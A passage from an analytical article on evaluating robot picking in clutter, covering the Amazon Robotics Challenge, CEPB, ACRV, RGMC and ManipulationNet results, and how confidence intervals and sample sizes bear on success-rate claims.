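To pick particular items, the software also had to track where each one lay. It did this by comparing pictures taken before and after the robot put the item into storage. This assumes that a robot has placed everything, but in the 2017 final, people had placed half of the items. That may be another reason why the best stowing robot came only fifth in that final.

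### NimbRo's artificial clutter

Like Cartman's team, NimbRo retrained its network on the new items, but it used more pictures and made them resemble contest scenes. A turntable rotated each item while a camera took 20 views in ten seconds. A team member could scan an item in three resting positions in about a minute, for 60 views in all. The background was red, like the totes, so that the colour showed through transparent items as it would in the contest.

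Schwarz and colleagues then used these pictures to make artificial scenes. The software took a real, labelled picture of a full tote or storage box and pasted five new items on top at random, partly covering the old items and each other. It made a new scene for every training step to prevent the network from memorising particular arrangements. Training could start immediately with Amazon's product pictures, and the software added the turntable pictures as they came in.

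After the contest, the team labelled the pictures from its final run and retrained the network with parts of the method removed. It measured intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the network's outline and the correct one, divided by the total area they cover.

| Training scenes | Mean IoU |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.720 |
| One new item per scene, so never covered | 0.642 |
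| Amazon's product pictures instead of the turntable's | 0.571 |
| One new item in an empty tote | 0.375 |

The drop from 0.720 to 0.571 is a rare measurement of how much the prior information matters. The method and the test scenes were the same, but Amazon supplied at most six views of an item, without the red background. Both figures again average over known and new items. If the change affected only the new items, and those made up half of the average, their IoU fell by about 0.30, twice the overall drop.

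The results also suggest that training on pictures of an item by itself prepares a robot poorly for recognizing it in clutter. Cartman's training pictures of new items showed them uncovered, which may be one reason its accuracy fell in crowded scenes. The two robots' scores don't show which method was better, because the teams used different measures and test pictures.

### CEPB's barred objects

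A laboratory benchmark has to publish its list of objects, so it can't surprise its users with new ones. In CEPB's second stage, D'Avella and colleagues instead let developers train on 30 of the 40 objects but not on the ten in the second subset, which include the baseball.

The robot first picks each barred object on its own, from the middle and the corners of the box. The laboratory then repeats the ordinary clutter test with only these ten objects. It must also report which failures occurred because the vision program could not find a suitable position for the gripper. The robot may take the objects in any order and put them anywhere on the second table, so it doesn't have to tell them apart. The stage therefore tests how well the robot grasps new objects, but provides little evidence of how well it identifies them.

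The same ten objects also appear in the first stage, where developers may train on them. A laboratory could therefore test a robot on them before and after training to measure the effect of familiarity while keeping the objects the same. D'Avella and colleagues did not make this comparison. Their published trial covers only the first stage with the first subset, and their vision program relied on a stored model of each object.

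A laboratory could easily break the rule and invalidate its result by training on the benchmark's whole image dataset. The dataset contains 10,000 computer-generated scenes for each of the four subsets and another 10,000 with all the objects, so the barred objects appear in 20,000 of the 50,000 scenes.

### Can a public object still be unseen?

Even in 2017, the robots' networks had already been trained on some images of everyday objects. The MIT-Princeton team started from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in many categories. Data gathered from across the web probably includes many pictures of Elmer's glue and Coca-Cola bottles, so a laboratory that starts from a model trained on such data can say only that it did not train the model further on the barred objects.

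Objects from standard sets pose a particular problem because they may already appear in a model's training data. D'Avella and colleagues found that most papers citing the YCB or ACRV benchmark used its objects but not its protocol. Many laboratories have therefore photographed these objects and recorded robots handling them. A model trained on pooled robot recordings may have seen robots pick up the YCB baseball, for example, even though the test treats it as unseen.

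Whether a robot's earlier exposure to the test objects matters depends on what the result is for. Most warehouse products have pictures online, so a robot that recognises the test objects from web pictures would keep that advantage in a warehouse. But it won't have practised grasping next month's products, so a success rate that depends on practice with the test objects will be too optimistic.

Revealing the items just before the run, as Amazon did, avoids most of the problem but works only once for each set of objects. A laboratory could also buy products that came onto the market after the model's training data ended. Other laboratories could repeat the test until newer models had seen those products too. A cheaper check is to test the robot on the barred objects and on newly bought ones of the same kinds. If it does clearly worse on the new purchases, the barred objects were probably familiar.

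### New objects on a packed shelf

Later systems can find objects without retraining for each new one. In *Towards robustly picking unseen objects from densely packed shelves*, Grotz, Atar and colleagues tested a suction robot whose vision network had been trained only on computer-generated pictures. The network had to separate the objects in a picture and recognise the same object in a later picture.

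The robot got some information about each item when it was stowed. A person scanned the barcodes of the item and the bin, then a camera photographed the bin, and the software used the picture to store a description of the item's appearance. When an order came in, the robot had to find the item again, which might have moved since. The bin picture provides more information than a product picture because it shows the actual item in its bin, but using it requires no training and fits into a warehouse's normal routine.

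In four trials, people stowed 173 objects in 16 bins, filling about 40% of the space. The robot picked 45 of the 68 requested items, an order completion rate of 66%. It made 92 attempts, of which 49% succeeded. The robot averaged about 52 picks an hour over the whole test.

In the two trials where items had moved more during stowing, the robot picked 16 of 34 requested items (47%), while in the other two it picked 29 of 34 (85%). The objects also differed between trials, so movement may not be the only reason for the gap. Grotz and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the gripper and the way the robot used it, which suggests that grasping generalised less well than vision. But the test had no comparison group of familiar objects, so it doesn't show whether the robot would have done better with them.

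### One hundred objects, one at a time

A general robot policy is a neural network that converts camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Developers train these policies on recordings of many tasks, often from several kinds of robot, hoping they will also work with new objects. *Robo Harness* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine such policies with a language model that controls the robot by writing and running its own programs.

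The test took place in simulation and used 100 rigid objects, including fruit, tools, cups and a calculator. The robot faced one object at a time and succeeded if it raised the object by at least 5 cm at any point within 2,000 simulation steps. It did not have to carry the object anywhere, put it down or distinguish it from others.

The researchers estimate that the nine policies had each learned from somewhere between about 4 and 17,000 hours of robot data. The three language models had none, although they could use ready-made tools for vision and grasp planning. Qu and colleagues report that the policies did no better than the language models, but note that this wasn't a controlled comparison. The policies controlled an arm at a table with the object in the middle, while the language models controlled a larger, two-armed robot that stooped to pick the object up from the floor.

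The results for individual objects are more informative than the ranking. Of the 13 methods, which included a simple, fixed picking program, ten lifted the baseball, but only one lifted the alarm clock, and only one other lifted the calculator. The average success rate would change considerably if the set contained more balls and fewer flat or awkwardly shaped objects.

*ZERITH V2.5* (Han, Ruby and colleagues, 2026) reports that three general policies succeeded in 97, 95 and 84 of 100 pick-and-place trials on a real robot. The best policy's training data included 6,000 hours of recordings from the same type of robot. Its 97% success rate would be evidence of how well it handles unseen objects only if the test objects did not appear in those recordings.

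### From the table to the crowded bin

Testing a robot on an isolated object on a table leaves out much of what makes warehouse picking difficult. Nothing covers the target, the gripper has free space on every side, and the robot cannot take the wrong item or pull out a neighbour with the right one. A robot that fails to lift an object from an empty table will probably also fail to get it out of a full bin, though a wall to press against occasionally helps. Success on the table is much weaker evidence of how the robot would perform in the bin.

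Cartman picked the 40 known items with an average reliability of 90% without clutter, while 72% of its attempts succeeded in the 7.2-hour test in clutter. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the long test used fewer items, included the four new ones and also counted identification errors as failures.

General policies can fail even when the target objects stay the same. LIBERO is a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and LIBERO-Plus changes details such as the layout, the camera position and the lighting. Han and colleagues list these success rates, some of which come from other studies with different test procedures:

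| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 97.6% | 49.1% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 85.7% |
| ZERITH V2.5 | 99.0% | 93.7% |

The three score almost the same on the original tasks but differ widely on the altered ones. A high score in one fixed scene therefore does not show that a policy can handle the random arrangements in a bin, let alone new objects.

A pick also involves more than lifting an object. Qu and colleagues trained their own model and tested it on RoboDojo, another set of manipulation tasks. The model succeeded in all three runs of the "general pickup" task but scored zero in all three runs of packing objects into a box.

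Grotz and colleagues' 66% on packed shelves is better evidence about warehouse picking than a much higher percentage from an empty table. But their robot used only suction and had a fresh picture of every bin, so the figure may not apply to a robot with another gripper or without such pictures.

### What a report has to state

A success rate on unseen objects is evidence of generalisation only if the report states what the robot was given beforehand. This includes pictures, scans, weights and names of the objects, training time, and any choices people made for individual items, such as which gripper to use. If the robot uses a pretrained model, the report should also state what is known about its training data and whether the test objects, or very similar ones, appear in it.

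Known and new items need separate scores under the same conditions. The order completion rate is less likely to mislead than the attempt success rate, because robots often start with the items they are most certain about, as Cartman and NimbRo did. A robot that is less certain about new items may leave them until last and run out of time, and its attempt success rate would then mostly reflect known ones.

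Results also need to be separate for different kinds of object. Suppose a robot that uses suction and jaws has to pick 100 different items:

| | Known items | New items |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 24 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Soft and mesh items | 21 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| All | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

The overall success rate is 75%, and the rate for new items is 60%. Neither figure would help a warehouse much in deciding which items to give the robot, because it handles new boxes as well as familiar ones, while its success with soft and mesh items depends heavily on training with them. If the team had 45 minutes to train on the new items, even the result for boxes shows only that the robot can learn to handle a new box in that time.

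## Repeating the test in other laboratories and later contests

To compare its robot with an earlier result, a laboratory has to repeat the test with the same objects, storage, work orders, and rules for running and scoring. It also needs instructions for placing every object and the earlier result for each run. If any of these is missing, a difference between two scores may come from the test rather than the robots.

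### Why nobody can rerun Amazon's contests

As Leitner and colleagues complained, outsiders lack most of these things for Amazon's contests. The Berlin team did recreate the 2015 layouts, but it had competed and so knew the shelf, the products and the layouts first-hand.

The 2017 contest would be even harder to repeat, because each team built its own storage. Teams also had only 45 minutes to prepare for the "new" items, while a laboratory repeating the test now would have had years.

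The ACRV benchmark, with its IKEA shelf and printed stencils, was meant to solve this problem. Its rules require every part of the robot to start at least 0.5 m from the shelf. The tote can stand anywhere within a 2 m area in front of the shelf but may not touch it, which makes it harder to catch dropped items in the tote, as several teams did in 2016. The clock starts only when the shelf is ready and the robot is working by itself.

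### A Baxter robot on the ACRV benchmark

Leitner and colleagues tried the benchmark with their robot from the 2016 contest, where it had come sixth in picking. They used one arm of a Baxter, a ready-made two-armed robot. They adjusted how it located the shelf and added prepared movements outside the shelf, but otherwise changed little.

The robot moved a depth camera in front of a bin, combined the pictures into a 3D model and divided the model into separate objects. A neural network then identified the objects, and the robot picked up the target with one of two suction cups. After three failed grasps, it skipped the item.

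The group ran each of the four arrangements, or setups, three times:

| Setup | What makes it difficult | Picks in each run | Success rate | Quickest pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | simple objects, such as a baseball and a glue bottle | 2, 4 and 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 min 38 s |
| 2 | a T-shirt and partly hidden targets | 0, 2 and 2 of 4 | 33% | 3 min 8 s |
| 3 | look-alikes, awkward shapes, objects that depth cameras see badly | 0, 1 and 0 of 4 | 8% | 1 min 39 s |
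| 4 | full bins, tiny, transparent and soft objects | 0, 0 and 0 of 6 | 0% | none |

Leitner and colleagues call the results on the first setup "quite consistent", although the robot picked everything in one run and only half in another. They do not explain the three misses.

In the first run of the second setup, the robot did not move after starting, and the group aborted the run. In the other two runs, it picked a total of four out of eight items. The 33% therefore combines a system failure with a 50% success rate on soft and partly hidden objects. Leitner and colleagues use this case to argue for reporting several consecutive runs, since a laboratory could otherwise leave out the failed one.

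The robot's vision failed in the third setup, where the targets included a softball, a plastic spatula and a soft toy bear behind several other objects. Black objects left holes in the depth data, so the robot could not tell the objects apart properly, and its motion planner then worked from incorrect data.

In the fourth setup, the robot failed to grasp any of the six targets: a USB cable, a green toothbrush, a DVD between two books, a nail, a pair of scissors and a rubber duck. Leitner and colleagues blame the difficulty of seeing the objects, finding a grasp and planning precise movements, and add that the suction cup was not designed for tiny objects. A score of zero does not show which of these problems mattered most or how close the robot came to succeeding.

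The group departed from its own protocol by publishing only the quickest pick for each setup, instead of the time of every pick, and by not moving the shelf between runs. A laboratory that follows the protocol exactly will therefore face a slightly harder test than the one that produced the 75% figure.

### CEPB's stages

CEPB is designed to show where a robot fails as well as how often. D'Avella and colleagues divide it into stages, some of which begin with simpler tests:

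| Test | What the robot has to do |
|---|---|
| Stage 1, vision | recognise each object alone in the middle of the box, lying in various ways |
| Stage 1, picking | pick each object alone from the middle and the four corners |
| Stage 1, clutter | pick mixed objects in any order |
| Stage 2 | repeat the picking and clutter tests with objects barred from training |
| Stage 3 | pick mixed objects in a prescribed order |

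In the vision test, the program must name the object correctly, and its outline of the object must overlap a hand-drawn one with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.75. In the other tests, the robot must move the object to a second table or area. Picking two objects at once counts as an error. If the robot tries the same target ten times without progress, the run ends.

For every failure, the laboratory must report whether the planner computed a bad path, the arm did not follow the path, the gripper failed to hold the object, or the robot dropped it on the way. In stage 3, it must also report when the robot broke the prescribed order. Each test has its own leaderboard.

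Comparing the tests helps locate a weakness. If a robot recognises a lone padlock but cannot pick it up, the vision program is probably not the main problem. If it picks up the padlock in the middle of the box but not in the corners, the cause is more likely to be the arm's reach or the walls. If it fails only in the mixed box, the cause is probably the clutter.

D'Avella and colleagues published a baseline only for the stage 1 clutter test with the easiest ten objects. Their robot had two fingers with a suction cup in each fingertip, and it always tried the highest object first. Over the three runs, it picked 19 of 30 objects (63%), and its average score was 1.22 out of a possible 1.83.

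The robot never emptied the box. In each run, the program that estimated the objects' positions eventually made the same mistake more than ten times in a row, which ended the run under the ten-attempt rule. The 11 objects left in the box are therefore weak evidence about the gripper, because the robot may never have had a fair chance to pick some of them.

Without results from the vision test, the baseline alone cannot show whether the program had trouble with the objects themselves or with the clutter. *CEPB dataset* reports a test of the same vision method, DOPE, on computer-generated pictures of the CEPB objects, where even a little clutter made the results drastically worse. D'Avella and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which programs did about 30% worse when other things partly covered the same objects. Clutter is therefore the more likely cause, although the transparent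 walls of the real box may have contributed.

### What component tests add

Another benchmark divides the pick itself into phases. Mnyusiwalla, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2019), in *A Bin-Picking Benchmark for Systematic Evaluation of Robotic Pick-and-Place Systems*, designed it around the work of the online supermarket Ocado, where several of them were employed. The robot empties a container that holds one kind of fruit or vegetable, and the laboratory records the phase in which each failure occurred:

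- Pre-grasping brings the tool close to the object, and includes moving other things out of the way.
- Grasping ends when the tool carries the object's full weight.
- Transport ends when the tool is above the second container.
- Placement succeeds if the robot deliberately releases the object from no more than 20 cm above that container.

Suppose two robots each try 100 objects once and deliver 60 of them. The table shows how many objects get through each phase:

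| Phase | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-grasping | 70 | 98 |
| Grasping | 65 | 95 |
| Transport | 62 | 62 |
| Placement | 60 | 60 |

Both robots score 60%, but they need different improvements. If robot A could reach every object and its later phases stayed as reliable, it would deliver about 86% of its objects. A better gripper would help it very little. Robot B drops a third of its objects on the way to the container, and without those drops it would deliver about 92%.

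A failure can appear in a later phase than the one that caused it. Mnyusiwalla and colleagues give the example of an object that falls during transport because the robot grasped it badly. They suggest changing one component and repeating the whole test to see which phases improve. In their trial, they fitted four different hands to the same arm and camera. This did not isolate the effect of the hand, because each hand needed its own grasp planning and control.

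Component tests also cannot replace the whole-system score. A part that works well alone may still fail when it receives imperfect information from the part before it, as happened to many teams in 2015. A laboratory needs the clutter test to find out whether a robot can do the job, and needs the other tests too if it wants to improve the robot.

The extra tests take time. If each of ten objects can lie in four poses and is tested in five positions, CEPB's single-object picking test has 200 combinations. Repeating each combination three times makes 600 picks, which would take almost seven hours at 40 seconds each. D'Avella and colleagues allow laboratories to use fewer poses, but the test still requires many more picks than the clutter test, where three runs with ten objects involve 30 picks. That may be why their own baseline includes only the clutter test.

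### RGMC in 2024

The first RGMC contest based on CEPB took place in Yokohama in May 2024. The teams had to empty a box of 20 objects from the easiest and the hardest subsets, in any order. RGMC announced four of the objects only an hour before the start, to test how well the robots coped with new things. Five teams competed:

| Team | Objects picked in three trials | Share of 60 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
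| THU-bot | 16, 19, 20 | 92% | 1.17 |
| AIDIN-ROBOTURY | 20, 8, 20 | 80% | 0.94 |
| THUDA | 14, 17, 10 | 68% | 0.78 |
| TCS Smart Machines | 2, 9, 7 | 30% | 0.36 |
| ICR USTC | 11, 6, 6 | 38% | 0.05 |

The two best robots clearly outperformed the CEPB baseline. Both emptied the box at least once, although half the objects came from the hardest subset. The box was also about as crowded as in the baseline. The dimensions in *CEPB dataset* imply about 109 cm² of floor space per object, compared with 125 cm² in the baseline's smaller box.

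AIDIN-ROBOTURY had the best single trial, but a loose bolt in its gripper ended its second trial after eight objects. The final ranking therefore does not show which of the top two robots picked better when working properly. The last two places are also doubtful, since neither team's scores fit the published formula and the lower-placed team picked more objects. Both teams had arrived late and had less time to test their robots in the hall.

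The lighting differed from that in every team's laboratory, so the teams had to adjust their robots' vision on the spot. The vision programs had little trouble with the four new objects, but the grippers often failed to hold them. Robots also struggled with nails, keys, and objects in corners or against the walls. On average, the teams that combined several ways of gripping did better than those with ordinary parallel jaws.

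### RGMC in 2025 and 2026

RGMC's 2026 rules describe the fixed picking order as a new difficulty compared with the 2024 contest, but teams already faced it in Atlanta in May 2025. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua team claims championship in premier robot competition* (2025), the robots had to move 20 different objects in a specified order. The university's JVD team, mostly undergraduates, won, but the announcement gives no scores.

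More is known about the robot that came second. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Reliable Sequential Object Picking in Clutter* how their Zhejiang University team dealt with the fixed order. If the robot could see the target clearly, it picked it up. If other objects covered the target, the robot moved them to places where they would hide as little as possible. If it had not seen the target at all, it used a map based on its earlier pictures to search where the object was most likely to be.

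In ten laboratory rounds, the robot picked 68% of the objects on average. In the contest, it picked two, one and eleven objects in three trials, of which one, one and eight were in the right order. With 20 objects per trial, that is 23% overall, or 17% if only objects in the right order count. Program errors stopped the robot from moving properly in the first two trials.

The third trial is the best one to compare with the laboratory result of 68%. The robot picked 55% of the objects, and 40% in the right order. It isn't clear whether the laboratory figure includes objects picked out of order, so the gap could be 13 or 28 percentage points. A researcher studying how well the method works can reasonably set aside the two trials in which the robot stopped working, but a buyer has to count them, because a robot that fails that often isn't ready for use, whatever its success rate in the laboratory.

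In the third trial and the laboratory rounds, the robot most often failed because it confused similar objects, such as black gloves and a black T-shirt, or because the camera measured transparent objects poorly. It also often had trouble with small objects in the corners of the box, as had the CEPB baseline and the 2024 teams. Since these robots were rather different, the difficulty probably comes from the walls of the box rather than from one robot's design.

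The Zhejiang robot also had an electromagnet in its gripper, next to a suction cup and soft fingers. It generally used the magnet for metal objects, suction for hard surfaces, and the fingers for soft or irregular objects. D'Avella and colleagues had left magnetic grippers out of CEPB's difficulty ratings because magnets work only on ferromagnetic objects, such as those made of ordinary steel.

This matters for the score because some of the hardest objects in CEPB are metal. The adjustable wrench is rated hard for all three kinds of gripper, and the nail is rated hard for jaws and suction. If they are made of ordinary steel, a magnet could lift both without a precise grasp. The nail would still be worth 2.75 points, more than twice as much as the tuna can. The magnet could also pull up a second metal object, which would count as an error. Yu and colleagues do not report a success rate for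 each way of gripping, so the magnet's contribution is unknown.

Using a magnet is legitimate, and a warehouse that sold many steel tools might want one. But its use shows that difficulty ratings can become outdated when designers add a kind of gripper that the questionnaire did not include. Reporting the number of picks for each object avoids this problem.

The most recent contest took place in Vienna on 2 June 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua's Youth2Real team excels at ICRA 2026 robotics competitions* (2026) reports that the Youth2Real team won, which means three different teams from the university won in three consecutive years. According to the programme of the workshop *Reproducible Benchmarking of Robotic Grasping and Manipulation*, a member of the team presented its robot in October as a system with several sensors and end-effectors for picking in a given order.

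Neither account gives the number of objects picked or the time taken. The robot did better than its rivals that day, but without those figures we can't tell whether it was better than the winners of 2024 or 2025. Until the scores are available, the 2024 contest remains the most useful for comparison, even though its task was easier.

### Why the objects spread and the protocols did not

D'Avella and colleagues found one or two papers for each earlier benchmark, not counting competitions or papers by the groups that had created it. Many more groups used the YCB and ACRV objects without following the protocols.

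D'Avella and colleagues give several reasons. The YCB protocols describe general tasks that do not suit the particular experiments most groups want to run. Some other benchmarks, including Ocado's, use objects that are too simple or too specialised. They also cite the fixed positions in the ACRV benchmark and in a grasp-planning benchmark. Some benchmarks, including Ocado's, had no website with a leaderboard where a community could form.

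These reasons are the opinions of researchers who were introducing a competing benchmark, not survey results. The last one is also incomplete, because the ACRV benchmark had few users even though Leitner and colleagues had planned a leaderboard for it. Mnyusiwalla and colleagues made their objects easy to get by publishing plans for 3D-printed fruit and vegetables and offering to lend their set to other groups, but that was not enough either.

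Incentives probably matter as well. A laboratory that buys standard objects avoids the work of choosing its own and can still design an experiment that suits its robot. Following a whole protocol takes days and may produce a low score, such as 0% on the hardest ACRV setup. The main reward is a comparison with other results, but the first laboratories to use a protocol have almost no other results to compare theirs with.

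Laboratories often adapt a benchmark instead of repeating it exactly. *Motion Generation With Environmental Constraints* (2026) describes a task inspired by the Ocado benchmark, in which a robot had to pick four items of one kind from a bin. The items were apples, tennis balls, cylinders or net bags of limes, so only the limes matched the original set. The researchers also tilted the bin by 5° so that the pile stayed against one wall and the robot did not need to find it with a camera. Mnyusiwalla and colleagues had stopped using ramps in their own container to keep it standard. The changes were sensible for testing movements that use contact with a wall, but the results cannot be compared with the original ones.

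Contests seem to be a better way to get people to use a protocol. Five teams used CEPB at RGMC in 2024, and the Zhejiang team ran ten rounds of a CEPB-based test in its own laboratory because of the contest. But the organisers combined two subsets that year and let a judge end a trial after five failures on the same object instead of ten, so those results do not belong on the same leaderboard as ordinary CEPB runs.

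Contests also exclude many groups. Calli and colleagues report that only 20 of the 31 teams selected across all RGMC tracks in 2024 took part on site. Two of the missing teams had withdrawn from the clutter track at the last minute.

### Remote robots and posted kits

*ManipulationNet* (2026) describes the problem as a conflict between three aims. A benchmark should use real robots, be open to many groups, and give results that others can trust. Simulations give up the first aim and contests the second. Object sets with a written protocol give up the third, because readers cannot check whether a laboratory followed the rules or reported all its runs. Two newer approaches try to meet more of these aims at once:

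| Approach | Same for everyone | What each team supplies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | objects, rules, judges and hall | robot and software | travel and a fixed date |
| Published protocol | objects and rules | robot and software | laboratories judge themselves |
| Remote robot | objects, rules, judges and robot | software | no test of new grippers or arms |
| Posted kit with central judges | objects, rules and judges | robot and software | reliance on video |

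In a remote-robot contest, teams submit programs and the organisers run them all on the same robot. RGMC did this during the pandemic. In a 2025 challenge for vision programs, the finalists' code ran live on a real robot arm. OpenCV, which develops a widely used vision library, lists 14, 13, 13 and 10 points for the four best entries. Two of them appear to be versions of one team's program, labelled "trained" (13 points) and "oneshot" (10 points). Both ran on the same robot, so the gripper cannot explain the three-point difference, although chance might.

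Intrinsic's *Accelerating advances in AI driven perception to unlock new value for industry* reports that most of the best programs combined pictures from several viewpoints. The company provided the robot and presents the result as support for its own approach. The finding is still useful, because a shared robot is a good way to compare vision programs. But such a test could not have shown the benefit of hardware such as the Zhejiang team's magnet or Cartman's sliding frame.

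RGMC added a Cloud Robotics track in 2026. South China University of Technology (2026) reports that its team came second in the track. The team's workshop talk was about pushing objects and shaping a rope on CloudGripper, a set of robots that researchers control over the internet. Neither task involves picking items out of clutter, so the track is not yet an alternative to the on-site picking contest.

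*ManipulationNet* lets laboratories keep their own robots. It sends them the objects and checks each run as follows:

1. The laboratory connects a separate camera and starts a program, which immediately registers the trial on a central server. Each team gets a limited number of trials, so it cannot try many times and submit only the best.
2. The server sends a random code that the team has to show to the camera. This proves that the team did not record the video beforehand.
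3. During the run, the server asks at random moments for a digital fingerprint of the current video frame. If anyone alters the frame later, the fingerprint no longer matches.
4. The laboratory uploads the video, and judges compare it with the log of the run before they score it.

For the clutter task, the server also sends the arrangement at the last moment. The arrangement shows where five of 16 YCB objects should appear in the camera's picture, and a person places them to match. The objects are spaced apart in the easiest scenes, close together in harder ones and on top of each other in the hardest. Laboratories can face the same scenes without having time to script for them, much as teams did in Amazon's 2015 contest.

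These checks make it much harder to hide failed trials or edit a video. They cannot guarantee that every laboratory places the objects equally carefully, and someone could steer the robot off camera without the judges noticing. Judges also have to watch every submission, which could cause delays if many laboratories take part.

The clutter task is also further from warehouse work than CEPB or the ACRV benchmark. The objects lie on an open table, with no walls or corners in the way, and the robot has to clear all five instead of finding particular ones. The published results are preliminary figures from the system's test period, and it is too early to say whether laboratories will adopt the system more readily than the earlier protocols. The announcement for the October 2026 workshop, which D'Avella helped organise, still said that most groups test their robots with their own procedures, which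 makes fair comparison difficult.

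## How much a few runs can show

A picking score is an estimate of the robot's true success rate, which is the share of items it would pick over a very large number of runs under the same conditions. If the robot repeated the run, it would probably pick a different number of items, so a result of 10 out of 12 is consistent with a range of true rates.

### A margin of error for picks

The Wilson interval gives this range from two numbers, the picks that succeeded and the total. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026), which tested robot programs 30 times per task, writes it out. With n picks, an observed success rate p and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

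centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z ÷ (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

For 10 of 12 picks, p is 0.833 and z²/n is 0.320. The centre is (0.833 + 0.160) ÷ 1.320 = 0.75 and the half-width is 0.20, so the interval runs from about 55% to 95%. If testers calculated such an interval for each of many robots, about 95% of them would contain that robot's true rate.

The same calculation for some results from the competitions and benchmarks gives:

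| Result | Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TU Berlin's winning run, 2015 | 10 of 12 | 83% | 55–95% |
| TU Berlin's later laboratory runs | 85 of 120 | 71% | 62–78% |
| ACRV baseline, easiest setup | 9 of 12 | 75% | 47–91% |
| ACRV baseline, hardest setup | 0 of 18 | 0% | 0–18% |
| MIT-Princeton stowing, 2017 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 84–100% |
| Cartman's grasps in the 2017 final | 33 of 52 | 63% | 50–75% |
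| Cartman's grasps in the 7.2-hour test | 622 of 863 | 72% | 69–75% |

The Berlin robot's later average of 71% is well inside the interval from its contest run. Cartman's 72% is also inside the interval from the final, so its lower rate in the final is not evidence that it did worse under contest conditions.

A simpler formula, the normal approximation, gives the interval p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed success rate and n is the number of runs. It is unreliable for small samples and extreme rates. For 10 successes in 12 runs it gives 62% to 104%, and for 0 in 18 it gives exactly 0%, which wrongly implies that the robot can never succeed. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) prefers the Wilson interval to this formula because its robot programs rarely succeeded.

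Other methods give slightly different limits. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) puts the lower limit for 20 successes in 20 trials at 83.2%, compared with 83.9% with Wilson's method. The difference is unimportant relative to the width of the interval.

### Telling 90% from 95%

A robot that picks 95% of its items makes half as many errors as one that picks 90%, which would matter a great deal in a warehouse. But a run of twelve picks is too short to distinguish them reliably. The better robot picks all twelve items 54% of the time, and the worse one 28% of the time.

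A tester who wants to compare two robots has to accept some risk of error. The usual choice is a 5% chance of finding a difference between equally good robots and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. The number of independent picks each robot needs is then roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates.

| True success rates | Picks needed per robot |
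|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | about 30 |
| 60% and 80% | about 80 |
| 60% and 70% | about 350 |
| 90% and 95% | about 430 |
| 90% and 99% | about 100 |

*Physical AI* uses a slightly more exact formula and gives 356 picks per robot to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one. The 430 picks per robot needed to distinguish 90% from 95% would take 36 runs of twelve items. At 15 minutes per run, that is nine hours for each robot, not counting the time to refill the shelf.

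Even a rough estimate of a success rate requires more trials than many laboratories run. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, notes that after ten trials, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. It recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task, which reduces the uncertainty to about 10 points.

Checking whether two robots' confidence intervals overlap, as readers often do, can hide a real difference. Suppose one robot picks 60 of 100 items and another picks 75 of 100. Their intervals, 50–69% and 66–82%, overlap, but a direct test of the difference shows that equally good robots would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) gives this as one reason to test the difference itself.

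### When one fault spoils a whole run

All these calculations assume that picks are independent, but picks within a run share a camera calibration, a layout, a gripper and a program. If the calibration is 2 cm off, the robot may miss every small item, and twelve such failures provide little more information than one.

Single faults had this effect at RGMC on both AIDIN-ROBOTURY in 2024 (a loose bolt) and Yu and colleagues in 2025 (program errors). Counting each trial's 20 objects as 20 independent tests makes both results look far more precise than they are.

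A safer method is to treat the run as the unit. The tester calculates a success rate for each run, then takes the average of these rates and their standard deviation s. With K runs, the 95% interval is

average ± t × s ÷ √K,

where t is 4.30 for three runs and 2.26 for ten. The table compares the two methods, with the run-based intervals cut off at 0% and 100%.

| Robot | Picks in three runs | Average | Picks as the unit | Runs as the unit |
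|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRV baseline, easiest setup | 2, 4 and 3 of 4 | 75% | 47–91% | 13–100% |
| CEPB baseline | 5, 8 and 6 of 10 | 63% | 46–78% | 25–100% |
| AIDIN-ROBOTURY, RGMC 2024 | 20, 8 and 20 of 20 | 80% | 68–88% | 0–100% |
| Zhejiang University, RGMC 2025 | 2, 1 and 11 of 20 | 23% | 14–35% | 0–92% |

The run-based intervals are wide partly because three runs are too few to estimate reliably how much runs vary. The intervals are also approximate, because the method assumes that run results follow a bell curve, which 20, 8 and 20 clearly do not. With ten runs that varied as much as the Zhejiang robot's three, the uncertainty would fall from 68 points either way to about 20.

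The variation between runs gives a rough check on whether dependence between picks is a serious problem. If picks are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the success rates of runs with m items should have a standard deviation of about √(p(1 − p)/m). For the CEPB baseline, this is 15 points, which matches the standard deviation observed across its three runs. For the Zhejiang robot, it is 9 points, but the observed figure is 28. By this estimate, the robot's 60 picks provided about as much information as seven independent ones.

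### Layouts, testers and drifting robots

Repeating a run on the same layout reduces only part of the uncertainty. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, separate the variation in a score into differences between layouts and differences between repeated trials on one layout. If a robot tries each of K random layouts J times, the variance of its average score is

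(V_layout + V_trial ÷ J) ÷ K.

More repeats shrink only the second term. However large J becomes, the variance can't fall below V_layout ÷ K.

Suppose a robot picks 70% of its items on average, each run has twelve items, and its true rate varies between layouts with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Ten runs on one layout estimate the robot's average rate with a standard error of about 16 points. Ten runs on ten different layouts take the same robot time and reduce the standard error to about 6 points.

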